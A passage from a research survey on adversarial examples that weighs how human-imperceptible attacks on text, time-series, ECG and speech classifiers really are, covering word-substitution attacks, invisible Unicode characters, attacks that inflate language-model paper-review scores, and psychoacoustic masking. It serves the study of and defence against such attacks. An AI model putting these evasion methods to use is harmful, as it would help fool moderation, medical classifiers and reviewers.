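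The survey also made participants unusually alert. They read in the introduction that a program might have replaced some words, and half of the reviews they then read one by one were altered. Online shoppers get no such warning and probably see few altered reviews. If attackers altered one review in a hundred and shoppers judged reviews as the participants did, they would suspect about 22 of the hundred, and on average fewer than one of those would be altered. Even readers who spot alterations better than chance would then have little reason to act on a suspicion.

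People with professional proficiency in English suspected more of the altered reviews (64.6%) than native speakers (57.0%) or people with limited proficiency (54.8%). This breakdown leaves out the untouched reviews, so the professional group may just be more suspicious of reviews in general rather than better at spotting altered ones.

### Why small studies give different answers

Researchers who propose a new attack often test it on only a few people. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' list of earlier work, the papers that introduced TextFooler, BAE and PWWS used two, three and six raters respectively. These small tests often make the attacks look better than the larger survey does.

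HydraText is an attack that searches for a text that fools the model while trying to change few words and keep the sentences similar to the originals. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced HydraText, describes a test in which five film fans rated altered reviews from 1 (machine-generated) to 5 (human-written). HydraText's reviews averaged 3.59, against 3.18 for PSO and 2.96 for GADe, two rival attacks. By majority vote, the volunteers gave the correct label to 77.78% of HydraText's reviews, 66.67% of PSO's and 62.96% of GADe's.

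PSO also appears in the larger survey, where its validity figure of 63.5% agrees with Liu and colleagues' result. The stealth results look very different. Liu and colleagues' volunteers gave PSO a score close to 3, which meant "not sure", but in the survey PSO was the most suspicious of the nine attacks, at 68.5%.

The gap probably has several causes. Liu and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 25% of the words, so their volunteers saw lighter edits. Their scale also let people answer "not sure", while the survey made them choose between "human" and "computer-altered". Liu and colleagues report no ratings for untouched reviews. People in the survey suspected a fifth of the real reviews, so real reviews would probably not score a perfect 5, and it is hard to know whether 3.59 is close to normal or well below it.

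The number of reviews is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues mention 400 altered reviews, but the three validity percentages could not come from a set of 400. They match 21, 18 and 17 out of 27, so each may be based on as few as 27 reviews.

A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how suspicious a text seems. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) illustrate this in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* with a review that praises a film "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". One attack drops a letter, changing "graced" to "gaced". TextFooler changes the phrase to "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike". Both changes are visible, but a reader might take the first for a typo, while hardly anyone would mistake the second for one. Tonni and colleagues therefore asked people to rate suspicion on a five-point scale.

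The number of raters matters because people disagree about the same text. In the votes from Morris and colleagues' test, which Tonni and colleagues reproduce, seven of the ten judges suspected one altered review and only five suspected another. How researchers combine the votes can also change the result a lot. Suppose each reader has a 40% chance of suspecting a text, independently of the others. The average suspicion is 40%, but a majority of five readers will suspect the text only 32% of the time, and at least one will suspect it 92% of the time. The last figure is probably the most relevant for a fake review on a public page, where one sceptical comment can warn everybody else.

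### Showing people the original

In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed people the original and altered texts together, with the changed words in colour, and asked them to score each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The scores measure how large the changes seem to someone who already knows about them, which the researchers call adversarial closeness. They don't measure whether readers would notice the changes on their own, because the colour reveals them.

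TextFooler made all the alterations. The average score was 2.94 for 603 pairs of film reviews and 2.82 for 1,800 pairs of customer reviews from Trustpilot. Raters called only 17.08% of the film pairs and 9.77% of the Trustpilot pairs "very close".

People did not agree more when they could see both versions of a text. When three people rated the same pair of film reviews, their scores differed from the middle score by an average of 0.61 points, out of a possible 1.33. Disagreement was the same in the earlier suspicion ratings of film reviews, which people gave without seeing the originals. All three raters gave the same score to only 14.29% of the film pairs and 7% of the Trustpilot pairs.

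Tonni and colleagues also checked three kinds of change that they thought readers would find odd. Changes to names stood out, with an average score of 3.12 across 100 Trustpilot pairs. In one pair, which the rater scored 5, cables imported "from the us and china" became cables imported "from the us and porcelain". Wrong word forms averaged 2.84 and stray foreign words 2.78, both close to the overall average, though only 22 pairs contained a foreign word. Together, the three kinds of change explained less than 1% of the variation in scores, so a filter for them would miss most of what makes an altered text seem far from its original.

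### Alterations in a long document

A changed word is easier to overlook in a research paper than in a 50-word review. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Breaking the Reviewer*, which studies attacks meant to raise the scores language models give to papers under review. Their 31 participants were master's and doctoral students who knew deep learning and natural language processing.

In the first task, participants saw a clean paper and an altered one and had to say which was altered. They then received a single altered paper, were told which kind of attack had changed it, and tried to find the altered paragraph. They could also answer that they couldn't tell.

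| Attack | What it changes | Picked the altered paper | Could not tell which paper | Found the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Letters | 62% | 55% | 96% |
| PuncAttack | Punctuation inside words | 88% | 41% | 69% |
| TextFooler | Words | 63% | 45% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 50% | 72% | 8% |
| StyleAdv | The style of whole sentences | 73% | 24% | 21% |

The success rates must leave out the people who couldn't tell, since 88% and 41% add up to more than 100%. All the percentages fit a total of 29 answers per attack. If that is right, BERT-Attack's 50% means four of eight people chose correctly, and another 21 couldn't tell. Even for PuncAttack, which put stray symbols inside words, only 15 of the 29 picked the right paper. The samples are too small for fine comparisons between attacks, but the differences in the last column are large.

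Misspellings were easy to miss until people knew to look for them, and then nearly everyone who gave an answer found the right paragraph. Dyrmishi and colleagues had left misspelling attacks out of their survey on the grounds that people detect them easily. Whether people do seems to depend on the length of the text and on whether they are looking for typos. People missed replaced words even when they were looking for them. BERT-Attack's changes were much harder to notice here than in the survey, where people suspected 63.9% of its short reviews. The length of the papers probably explains much of the difference, and an odd noun may also stand out less in academic prose.

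Lin and colleagues attribute BERT-Attack's stealth to synonyms that preserve the meaning, but in their own sample sentence the attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which means the opposite. This suggests that the change is hard to notice because the new phrase reads naturally, so a reader without the original sees no sign of it.

### Text that looks identical on screen

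All of these alterations are visible to a reader who looks in the right place. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) studied invisible alterations, which leave the text on the screen unchanged.

A computer stores text as numeric codes, usually Unicode, and software uses them to draw the characters on the screen. Different sequences of codes can look the same. For example, the Latin letter "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart have different codes but look alike in most fonts. Some codes are invisible, and others change the order in which characters appear or delete an adjacent character. A reader sees only the displayed text, but a language model processes the codes, so a word that looks familiar on the screen may give the model an unfamiliar sequence of codes.

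Boucher and colleagues found that a single change of this kind could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models, and that three could make most of them useless. The systems they tested included commercial products from Microsoft and Google. With ten changes allowed, their attacks worked about as well as five earlier attacks that alter the visible text. However, invisible characters had no effect on the toxic-comment, name-recognition and sentiment models they tested, perhaps because the software that splits text into units ignored these characters.

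Attacks that insert invisible characters come closest to the imperceptible changes that researchers have sought for images. They are an exception to Morris and colleagues' remark that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. A perturbation budget doesn't measure their visibility, since an attacker can keep adding invisible characters without changing what the reader sees.

A program that checks character codes immediately finds a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word or an invisible character. The website *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, by Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, has a checker where anyone can paste a suspect text.

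The remedy is normalisation, which converts text to a standard form before the model receives it. It removes invisible characters, replaces lookalikes with their most common counterparts, and puts the character codes in the order the characters appear on screen. Lookalikes are the hardest part because Unicode is so large that a full list of replacements is difficult to compile. The rules also have to suit the language, since a Cyrillic letter is ordinary in a Russian sentence. Boucher and colleagues warn that a defence designed for English may not work for a multilingual search engine.

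A more general method is to draw the text as an image and have character-recognition software read it back, so that the model works from what a person would see. Boucher and colleagues tried this on a system that translates English into French. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used lookalikes. But the software sometimes misread unaltered text, which lowered translation scores on that text by 6.2%.

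A simple program can therefore easily detect a change that no reader can see. Conversely, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) found in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* that people can readily recognise harmful text that automated moderation misses, so human readability and automated moderation are only weakly aligned.

### Does the attacker need to hide from readers?

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that many real attackers of text have no reason to hide their changes. Someone who posts abuse online wants the filter to let it through and the victim to understand it, and obvious tampering need not prevent either. Chen and colleagues therefore consider limits on sentence similarity or perplexity unnecessary in security research. They would judge an attack mainly by whether it fools the filter, keeps its message and needs few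 queries, and treat small changes and good prose as secondary.

Subtle attacks can even defeat the attacker's purpose by weakening the message. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, PWWS replaced words in an offensive sentence with supposed synonyms, turning "toaster" into "wassailer" and losing most of the offence. A cruder edit, of the sort real users make, was obvious but kept the message. The paper also cites earlier security research which found that people who promote illicit goods online use simple tricks rather than the elaborate methods in the academic literature.

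The usual answer is that it depends on who reads the text. Tonni and colleagues give fake reviews and phishing emails as examples, since these must get past a filter and then convince a person. Standard security advice is to look for errors and other signs of poor writing in a suspicious email, so clumsy changes could make the attack fail once a person reads it.

Chen and colleagues largely accept this, acknowledging that spam and fake news get a better response if they are fluent and look natural. They say they only want to give these qualities lower priority when they conflict with the attacker's main goals. Their experiments cannot show how much natural wording helps spam and fake news, because hardly any of the attacks on these texts fooled the classifier. The highest success rates were 7.2% on a collection of unreliable news and 2.2% on a collection of spam, compared with 85.4% on a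 collection of hateful and offensive tweets.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about which attackers researchers should have in mind. The victim of an insult can usually still understand an altered word, so the sender loses nothing by changing it. A forger, however, needs readers to believe the altered text. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a fake news item in which an attack had changed the names, including one to "Donald Hobo". The detector no longer classified the item as fake, but few readers would have believed it.

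## Which distance between two time series matches how similar they are?

Common distances can disagree even about a series of five points. Take a flat signal with one spike, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Version A moves the spike one step earlier, giving (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Version B adds 0.3 to every value, giving (0.3, 0.3, 1.3, 0.3, 0.3). The Euclidean distance from the original is 1.41 for A and 0.67 for B, so an attacker limited to a Euclidean distance of 1 could use B but not A.

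Whether this makes sense depends on what the numbers record. If they are a patient's temperature in degrees above normal, B could be the start of a fever, while A could just reflect a clock that runs slightly slow. If they come from a sensor whose zero point drifts, B means nothing and the timing of the spike may be what matters.

### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches or compresses time by letting a point in one series match several neighbouring points in the other, as long as the matches stay in order and the two ends line up. Let C(i, j) be the lowest cost of matching the first i points of x with the first j points of z. A program starts from C(1, 1) = |x₁ − z₁| and fills in a grid, ignoring any cell that would lie outside it:

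C(i, j) = |xᵢ − zⱼ| + min{ C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1) }

The DTW distance is the value in the last cell. The method closely resembles the one for edit distance, and for version A it gives this grid:

| Original | A: 0 | A: 1 | A: 0 | A: 0 | A: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

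DTW matches the original's first two zeros to A's first zero, the original's spike to A's spike, and the original's last zero to A's last two, so A's DTW distance is 0. Stretching doesn't bring version B any closer, because every value in B is at least 0.3 away from every value in the original. B's DTW distance is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. DTW therefore reverses the Euclidean ranking.

A DTW distance of 0 between two different series is convenient if timing doesn't matter, but sometimes timing matters most. For example, the DTW distance between (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) is 0, although the spikes are evenly spaced in the first series and unevenly spaced in the second. If each spike is a heartbeat, the second series has an irregular rhythm, the typical sign of atrial fibrillation. An attacker could therefore change the correct diagnosis while keeping the DTW distance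 at 0.

Some versions of DTW use a warping window, which limits how far a point may move in time. A window prevents this problem only if it is narrower than the shifts that matter. In the example, the middle beat moves by a single step, so the window would have to be narrower than one step.

### The case for a DTW budget

In *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022) introduce a framework called DTW-AR and argue that attacks on time series should use dynamic time warping (DTW) instead of Euclidean distance. In one of their examples, a signal's frequency shifts because its source is moving. The shifted signal stays close to the original under DTW but is far from it under Euclidean distance. DTW seems right for recognising a sound, but not for a radar speed gun, which measures this shift.

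Belkhouja and colleagues object to Euclidean distance mainly because an attack that stays within a Euclidean budget may change a series' true class. In WISDM, a collection of motion-sensor recordings, some series from different classes are no more than 2 apart. Two standard attacks needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the inputs. An attack with that budget could therefore turn a series into one that really belongs to another class, although the comparison doesn't show how often this happens. They also plot one dataset under both Euclidean distance and dynamic time warping, and its classes separate better under dynamic time warping.

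They also tested a simple classifier that gives each series the label of its nearest neighbour under DTW, with less encouraging results. It was right for 85% of the series in one dataset but only 56% in another, Epilepsy, where a neural network reached 95%. The nearest neighbour may still be fairly far away, so this doesn't rule out a small DTW budget. But series that are close under DTW don't always belong to the same class.

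An attacker who searches in small steps would have to refill the DTW grid after every step, and the computation for each refill grows with the square of the series' length. Belkhouja and colleagues instead draw one alignment at random, keep it fixed, and compute only the cost along it, so the computation grows in proportion to the length. Because DTW is the lowest cost over all alignments, a series that meets the budget along one alignment also meets the DTW budget. Different random alignments lead to different adversarial examples.

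The search minimises the sum of two terms. The first falls as the model moves towards a wrong answer that the attacker has chosen. The second is

α₁ × (cost along the random alignment) − α₂ × (cost along the diagonal)

The diagonal alignment matches each point with the one at the same position, as Euclidean distance does. In the attack tests both weights were 0.5, so the search favoured series that differed more from the original at matching positions. Belkhouja and colleagues want this because it leads to examples that Euclidean methods miss. An observer who lays one trace over the other would probably find the change easier to see.

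### What the containment theorem proves

The framework's first theorem compares the series that each budget allows. For the same bound δ,

{x′ : DTW(x, x′) ≤ δ} ⊃ {x′ : ‖x − x′‖₂² ≤ δ}

The proof is short. The diagonal is one of the alignments that DTW considers, so the lowest cost can't exceed the cost along the diagonal. If the cost of matching two points is their squared difference, the diagonal cost is the squared Euclidean distance. Every series in the Euclidean set is therefore also in the DTW set, and the DTW set usually contains others as well. (A perfectly flat original is an exception, because stretching it changes nothing.)

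In the five-point example, using squared differences, version A has a squared Euclidean distance of 2 and a DTW distance of 0, while version B has 0.45 for both. A bound of 0.5 on these values therefore allows only B under Euclidean distance but allows both versions under DTW. The two distances have to use the same point-by-point measure. If DTW used absolute differences instead, B's DTW distance would be 1.5, so B would exceed the DTW bound but stay within the Euclidean one.

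Belkhouja and colleagues take the theorem as evidence that DTW suits time series, but it implies only that the attacker's best achievable success rate cannot fall when there are more series to choose from. Raising the Euclidean budget would have the same effect, and that would not show that the attack had become harder to notice.

The theorem also counts against the objection to Euclidean distance. If the Euclidean set contains series that really belong to another class, the DTW set with the same bound contains all of them too. DTW can be safer only with a smaller bound, and the theorem doesn't determine how much smaller. A fair comparison would first find the bound for each distance at which people notice changes equally often, and then compare attack success rates.

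The researchers themselves found that two series can have a small DTW cost without being similar. Some alignments match a few points of one series with very many points of the other. In one example, an attack along such an alignment produced a signal that didn't resemble the original, so they excluded these alignments.

The results on adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs that keep their original labels, support DTW better than the theorem does. If the attacks often changed the true class, the model would be learning from wrong labels. Training with DTW-AR examples raised accuracy on unaltered heart recordings from 70% to 75%, while each Euclidean method lowered accuracy on at least one dataset. This suggests that the DTW-AR examples mostly kept their correct labels, but it is little evidence of whether anyone would notice them.

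### Transport distance

The Wasserstein distance, also called the transport or earth mover's distance, treats a series as piles of earth along the time axis. It measures the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. Wessell (2023), in *The Evaluation of Distance Metrics for Generating Adversarial Perturbations*, gives a simple formula for a series with one value per time step:

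W(u, v) = Σᵢ | (u₁ + … + uᵢ) − (v₁ + … + vᵢ) |

The running totals of the original are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and those of version A are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. They differ by 1 in one place, so the transport distance is 1. Of the three distances, only transport distance reflects how far the spike has moved. In a longer series, moving the spike two steps instead of one would raise the transport distance to 2, while the Euclidean distance would stay at 1.41 and DTW at 0.

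The transport distance between the original and version B is undefined. The original's values add up to 1 and B's add up to 2.5, so the original doesn't contain enough earth to build B. The formula still gives 4.5, but that result depends on where the extra earth lies. Adding 0.3 to the first value alone gives 1.5, while adding it to the last alone gives 0.3.

One correction is to divide each series by its total before computing the distance. This lowers B's distance to 0.72, making B a smaller change than A, so the ranking depends on which correction is used. Dividing by the total also fails for a heartbeat trace whose values sum to zero. Wessell acknowledges in a footnote that the distance is undefined for series with unequal sums, but uses it anyway because it has worked well elsewhere in machine learning.

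Wessell also illustrates the method with two similar-looking curves that have a Wasserstein distance of 0.25, an L1 distance of 24.0 and an L2 distance of 2.45. The formula above can't have produced the 0.25, because its result is always at least half the L1 distance. Wessell may have averaged over the time steps, or used a form of the distance that compares the two collections of values and ignores their order. That form would give a distance of zero between the original and version A, or any other rearrangement of the original's values.

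### Smoothness, trend and summary statistics

Other researchers limit both the size and the kind of change an attacker may make. *GENADA* (2026), which presents an attack on time-series classifiers, notes that recent work assesses imperceptibility by smoothness and bounded variation as well as by norms.

Smoothness is a response to the jagged changes that standard attacks produce. If every point moves up or down by the same amount, the perturbation looks like a series of sudden steps. Pialla and colleagues, whose work *Fre-CW* (2025) summarises, added a smoothness penalty to one of these attacks. Write p for the perturbation. A common penalty of this type, the fused lasso, is

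λ₁ Σ |pₜ| + λ₂ Σ |pₜ − pₜ₋₁|

The first sum keeps the change small, and the second keeps it from jumping between steps. The second sum also measures how much the attack changes the local trend, because pₜ − pₜ₋₁ is the amount by which the attack alters the rise or fall from one step to the next. This sum is 0 for version B, which keeps every rise and fall, and 4 for version A.

Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that people easily see slow changes, such as a shift in level, and tend to overlook fast oscillations because these look like noise. Their attack, SFAttack, splits the perturbation into frequencies, removes the lowest quarter and scales up the rest to restore the perturbation's original size. It also concentrates the change on the stretch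 of the series that best separates the classes. Version B is a pure shift in level, the smoothest possible change, so this filter would remove it completely.

Either view could be right, depending on the recording. A heartbeat trace often drifts up and down as the patient breathes, so a cardiologist may think nothing of a slow change, while an electrically noisy sensor makes fast oscillations look ordinary. Gu and colleagues support their view with example plots and three computed measures. These are their results for a neural network that classifies heartbeats:

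| Attack | Success rate | L2 | DTW | Low-frequency part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one large step) | 78.3% | 17.91 | 204.89 | 5.17 |
| PGD (many small steps) | 84.1% | 14.78 | 217.45 | 5.81 |
| C&W (penalises distance) | 81.3% | 16.62 | 197.85 | 5.43 |
| Pialla and colleagues' smooth attack | 82.1% | 15.77 | 209.43 | 5.17 |
| SFAttack | 82.6% | 13.25 | 167.42 | 2.41 |

SFAttack has the lowest value on all three measures. Its low-frequency value is small partly because the attack filters out low frequencies. When Gu and colleagues switched the filter off, that value rose to 5.39, but the L2 and DTW distances were still lower than those of the other four attacks. The choice of measure matters more for those four, since PGD made smaller changes than C&W according to L2 but larger ones according to DTW.

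Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, define similarity through summary statistics, such as the mean, the standard deviation and kurtosis, which reflects how extreme the outlying values are. An altered series counts as similar if every chosen statistic Sᵢ stays within its own limit:

|Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ for every i

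They reason that analysts often understand a time series through its statistics rather than its raw values. In practice, the attack adds up the differences in the statistics and minimises the total together with a term for fooling the model, rather than enforcing each limit separately.

Version A passes this test because moving a spike doesn't change any of the three statistics. Version B raises the mean from 0.2 to 0.5 and leaves the other two unchanged. But none of these statistics depends on the order of the values, so a heartbeat played backwards or sorted from lowest to highest would also pass. The definition is useful only if the list includes some statistics that depend on order.

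Belkhouja and Doppa also alter series with polynomials instead of adding a perturbation, and argue that this allows adversarial examples that addition can't produce. For a single series this can't be right, because adding x′ − x turns x into any x′. Polynomials can make a difference when one transformation has to work on many series, a setting they also consider.

The measures disagree about the five-point example as follows.

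| Measure of the change | A: spike moved | B: 0.3 added | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single difference (L∞) | 1 | 0.3 | B |
| Euclidean distance (L2) | 1.41 | 0.67 | B |
| Change in local trend | 4 | 0 | B |
| DTW, absolute differences | 0 | 1.5 | A |
| Transport distance | 1 | Undefined | – |
| Change in the mean | 0 | 0.3 | A |
| Shift in level (the lowest frequency) | 0 | 0.67 | A |

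Normalising the data can also determine which version is closer to the original. Subtracting each series' mean before comparing them makes version B identical to the original and leaves version A as far from it as before.

### Comparing with the class instead of the original

An observer who never sees the original can still know what a normal heartbeat looks like. Wang and colleagues designed a measure for this situation, which they call the camouflage coefficient, and built it into their TSFool attack. Suppose an altered series x′ comes from class i and the model wrongly assigns it to class j. Then

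C(x′) = (‖x′ − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖x′ − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ)

where mᵢ is the average of all the series in class i and dᵢ is the average distance of those series from mᵢ. Dividing by dᵢ and dⱼ adjusts for the fact that some classes are more varied than others. A coefficient below 1 means that the altered series still lies relatively closer to its own class. Above 1, Wang and colleagues consider the attack a partial failure, because the series now resembles the class that the model chose.

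The coefficient combines stealth with validity, and it can rank attacks in a different order than the size of the change does. Across ten datasets, Boundary Attack, an older method, changed the series by an average of 3.0% of the data's range and had a coefficient of 0.88. TSFool made larger changes, averaging 4.6%, but had a lower coefficient of 0.81.

However, a class average can look unlike the members of the class. Suppose a class consists of three series, each with a single spike of height 1, at the second, third or fourth step. Their average is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0), a low plateau. An altered series with this shape would get a coefficient of 0, the best possible score, although no member of the class looks like it. The measure compares series position by position, so it handles differences in timing as poorly as Euclidean distance does.

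Wang and colleagues also report DTW distances on ECG200, a public dataset of heartbeats labelled as normal or as showing signs of a heart attack. The average distance between original and altered heartbeats was 0.64 for TSFool and 1.17 for PGD. At first sight, TSFool's changes are about half as large as PGD's.

But TSFool altered only selected heartbeats, while PGD altered all 100 in the test set. TSFool looks for series that the model already misclassifies even though they fit well into their true class. It then takes the nearest correctly classified series and moves it towards the misclassified one. These targets are probably easier than average. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of TSFool that attacks every heartbeat. Its changes averaged 10.4% of the data's range, compared with 4.4% for the standard version and 9.2% for PGD, though it still had a better camouflage coefficient than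 PGD (0.77 against 0.97). They give no DTW distance for this version, so the choice of targets may explain much of the gap between 0.64 and 1.17.

### Forecasting

A forecasting model predicts future values from recent ones, and research on attacking such models has mostly borrowed its distance measures from work on images. *Fre-CW* criticizes earlier work for this and proposes an attack that takes frequencies into account. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) keeps the usual small bound on the perturbation but adds a rule that has no counterpart for single images.

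The 2026 paper requires the same change to a given moment in every window that includes it, because forecasting models read a series through a sliding window. With a window of three steps, the original five-point series becomes (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and the same spike appears in all three. An attacker who treats each window separately could raise the spike to 1.3 in the first and lower it to 0.7 in the second. Each change is within a bound of 0.3, but no single recording could contain both, and a program that kept the previous window would detect the contradiction.

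Validity is also harder to define for forecasts, because there is no class label to preserve. If an attacker adds 0.3 to every past value, as in version B, a good model should probably raise its forecast by about 0.3. The forecast is then less accurate, even though the model responded sensibly to the data it received.

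## Can people or statistical tests spot an altered time series?

Few researchers have shown altered time series to people. Wessell did so in an undergraduate honours thesis at Emory University to find out whether the choice of distance measure affects what medical professionals notice.

Wessell attacked neural networks that classify heartbeats and kept the changes small under one of four measures: Euclidean distance (L2), the largest single difference (L∞), the Wasserstein distance, or a weighted mix of L2 and Wasserstein. These measures have no common scale, so Wessell compared attacks with similar success rates, which were 90% to 95% for all but one combination of model and dataset. Six professionals from Emory University Hospital who had experience with heart recordings looked at 206 altered heartbeats and 13 real ones, drawn as plain black lines, and marked each as natural or computer-generated.

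| Distance that the attack kept small | Heartbeats | Suspected |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 30 | 60.0% |
| L∞ | 29 | 56.9% |
| Wasserstein | 28 | 54.2% |
| Mixed, 10% Wasserstein | 30 | 57.8% |
| Mixed, 25% Wasserstein | 29 | 55.7% |
| Mixed, 75% Wasserstein | 30 | 56.7% |
| Mixed, 90% Wasserstein | 30 | 55.0% |
| None (real heartbeats) | 13 | 48.7% |

Overall, the readers suspected 56.6% of the altered heartbeats and 48.7% of the real ones. The study included only 13 real heartbeats, so the eight-point gap could be due to chance. In the large survey of altered reviews, people suspected a similar share of the altered texts but only 21% of the unaltered ones.

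Readers suspected the heartbeats made with the L2 distance most and those made with the Wasserstein distance least, but Wessell found no statistically significant difference. The thesis gives a "confidence level" of 0.2 that these two results differ. This is almost certainly a p-value, because repeating the test with the published averages and standard deviations gives 0.19. If the choice of distance made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in five. This is weak evidence for the Wasserstein distance, but stronger than 20% confidence would be.

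One of the readers told Wessell afterwards that physicians have very little experience with single heartbeats. People who mistake half of the real heartbeats for artificial ones can't reveal much about which distance hides a change best. But fuller recordings might not solve the problem. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, which is about generating heart recordings, not attacks, three cardiologists sorted 50 samples into real and generated and were right 52%, 44% and 44% of the time.

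### Clinicians with more to go on

Clinicians were much better at spotting alterations when they could compare two versions of a longer recording. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) showed two specialists 100 pairs of recordings, each pair containing an original and its altered version. The recordings lasted from 9 to about 60 seconds. The specialists picked out the altered version in 95% of pairs when a standard attack (PGD) had made the changes. PGD leaves square steps in the trace, which a heart does not produce.

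Han and colleagues then designed an attack that replaces each point of the perturbation with a weighted average of its neighbours. The specialists identified only 62% of these smoothed versions. Han and colleagues call them indistinguishable from the originals, which overstates the result, because two people guessing on 100 pairs each would do this well less than once in a thousand tries. Smoothing also tends to shrink a perturbation, since neighbouring ups and downs cancel, and this may be part of why the changes were harder to see.

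Smoothness also mattered to people without medical training. In *ECGadv*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) recruited 57 people online, showed them an original trace with two altered versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. One version came from an attack that kept the L2 distance small, and the other from an attack that kept the perturbation smooth, as measured by the variance of its step-to-step changes. Five people judged each of 600 sets, and the majority chose the smooth version in 81% of them.

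Chen and colleagues first considered dynamic time warping (DTW), because earlier studies of line charts found that its rankings of curves match people's more closely than Euclidean distance's do. But an attack that minimised a version of DTW produced suspicious spikes. Sentence encoders had shown a similar weakness under attack. Each step of the DTW attack's search also took about 12 seconds instead of 0.05.

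Three cardiologists also diagnosed a shuffled set of 12 of the original traces and 36 altered versions. Each gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. This is good evidence of validity but little evidence of stealth, because the same result held for the L2 attack, which Chen and colleagues criticise for adding small peaks that are almost impossible in a real heart rhythm.

The cardiologists noticed some of the changes but thought instrument noise might have caused them. They also diagnosed the rhythm from the gaps between peaks, while most of the changes lay in the valleys. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack fools the classifier without arousing suspicion. That may well be right, but the changes the cardiologists noticed escaped suspicion because instrument noise could explain them.

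These three studies of altered heart recordings used eleven medical experts in total. Wang and colleagues used volunteers in a small test of their camouflage coefficient, which measures how well an altered series fits its own class. The volunteers thought that five of seven series altered by TSFool fitted their own class better than the class the model had chosen. In all seven direct comparisons, they thought TSFool's version fitted better than PGD's. The test supports the coefficient as a measure of resemblance, but the volunteers didn't have to decide whether anything looked tampered with.

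### Hiding a sound beneath other sounds

Sound recordings are time series too, and researchers know far more about what people can hear than about what they notice in a plotted line. A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called frequency masking. *Dompteur* *(2021)*, a paper on defending speech-recognition systems, also describes temporal masking, which happens because hearing takes a moment to recover after a loud sound. Even in silence, people hear a sound only above a certain level, which depends on the sound's frequency.

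Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, use masking in place of an Lp norm. They cut a recording into short overlapping windows and calculate how strong each frequency is in each window. The strongest peaks count as maskers, and each one raises the hearing threshold around it, less and less with distance. Combining these effects with the threshold in silence gives θ(k), the level below which an added sound at frequency k should go unheard. If p(k) is the level of the added sound and there are K frequencies, the penalty for audible changes is

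(1/K) Σ max{ p(k) − θ(k), 0 }

Suppose a vowel raises the hearing threshold to 40 decibels at one frequency, while the threshold at a distant frequency stays at 10. An added sound of 35 decibels contributes nothing to the sum at the first frequency, because it is below the threshold, but contributes 25 at the second. An L∞ limit ignores this difference. Attacks made under that limit tend to spread a little noise evenly over the whole recording, including the quiet parts, where people can hear it.

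Qin and colleagues' attack first finds a small perturbation that makes the speech recogniser output a sentence the attacker chose. It then drops the size limit and instead reduces a penalty on changes that louder sounds don't cover, so a covered change can be fairly loud. The attack produced the chosen sentence every time, and they report that a listening study confirmed the changes were effectively imperceptible. They also built a version meant to survive being played through a loudspeaker, which they tested in simulated rooms. It needed stronger changes, which they acknowledge are easier to hear.

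Schönherr and colleagues developed a similar attack at about the same time, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). They took their thresholds from MP3 compression, which saves space by discarding sounds people are unlikely to hear. For some recordings, listeners found it almost impossible to tell the original from the altered version, even when they compared the two directly through headphones. Other recordings were easier to tell apart, probably because they had less loud sound to mask the changes.

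Later work shows the same trade-off between stealth and success. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, search for a working attack and hide it at the same time, whereas most methods find the attack first and then hide it. Their altered recordings did better in a listening test, but the recogniser made more errors in reproducing the attacker's sentence. *Dompteur* uses the hearing thresholds for defence, forcing attackers to make changes that people can hear.

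Listeners can understand an altered recording and still hear noise in it. In a test for *SirenAttack* *(2019)*, an attack on audio classifiers, people identified the right word in 93.5% of the original clips and 92.0% of the altered ones. Nobody heard the word that the attack had made the classifier output. But 38.5% of participants found the altered clips a little noisy, and another 10.5% found them noisy. Very few thought the noise came from the clips themselves, much as the cardiologists had blamed their instruments.

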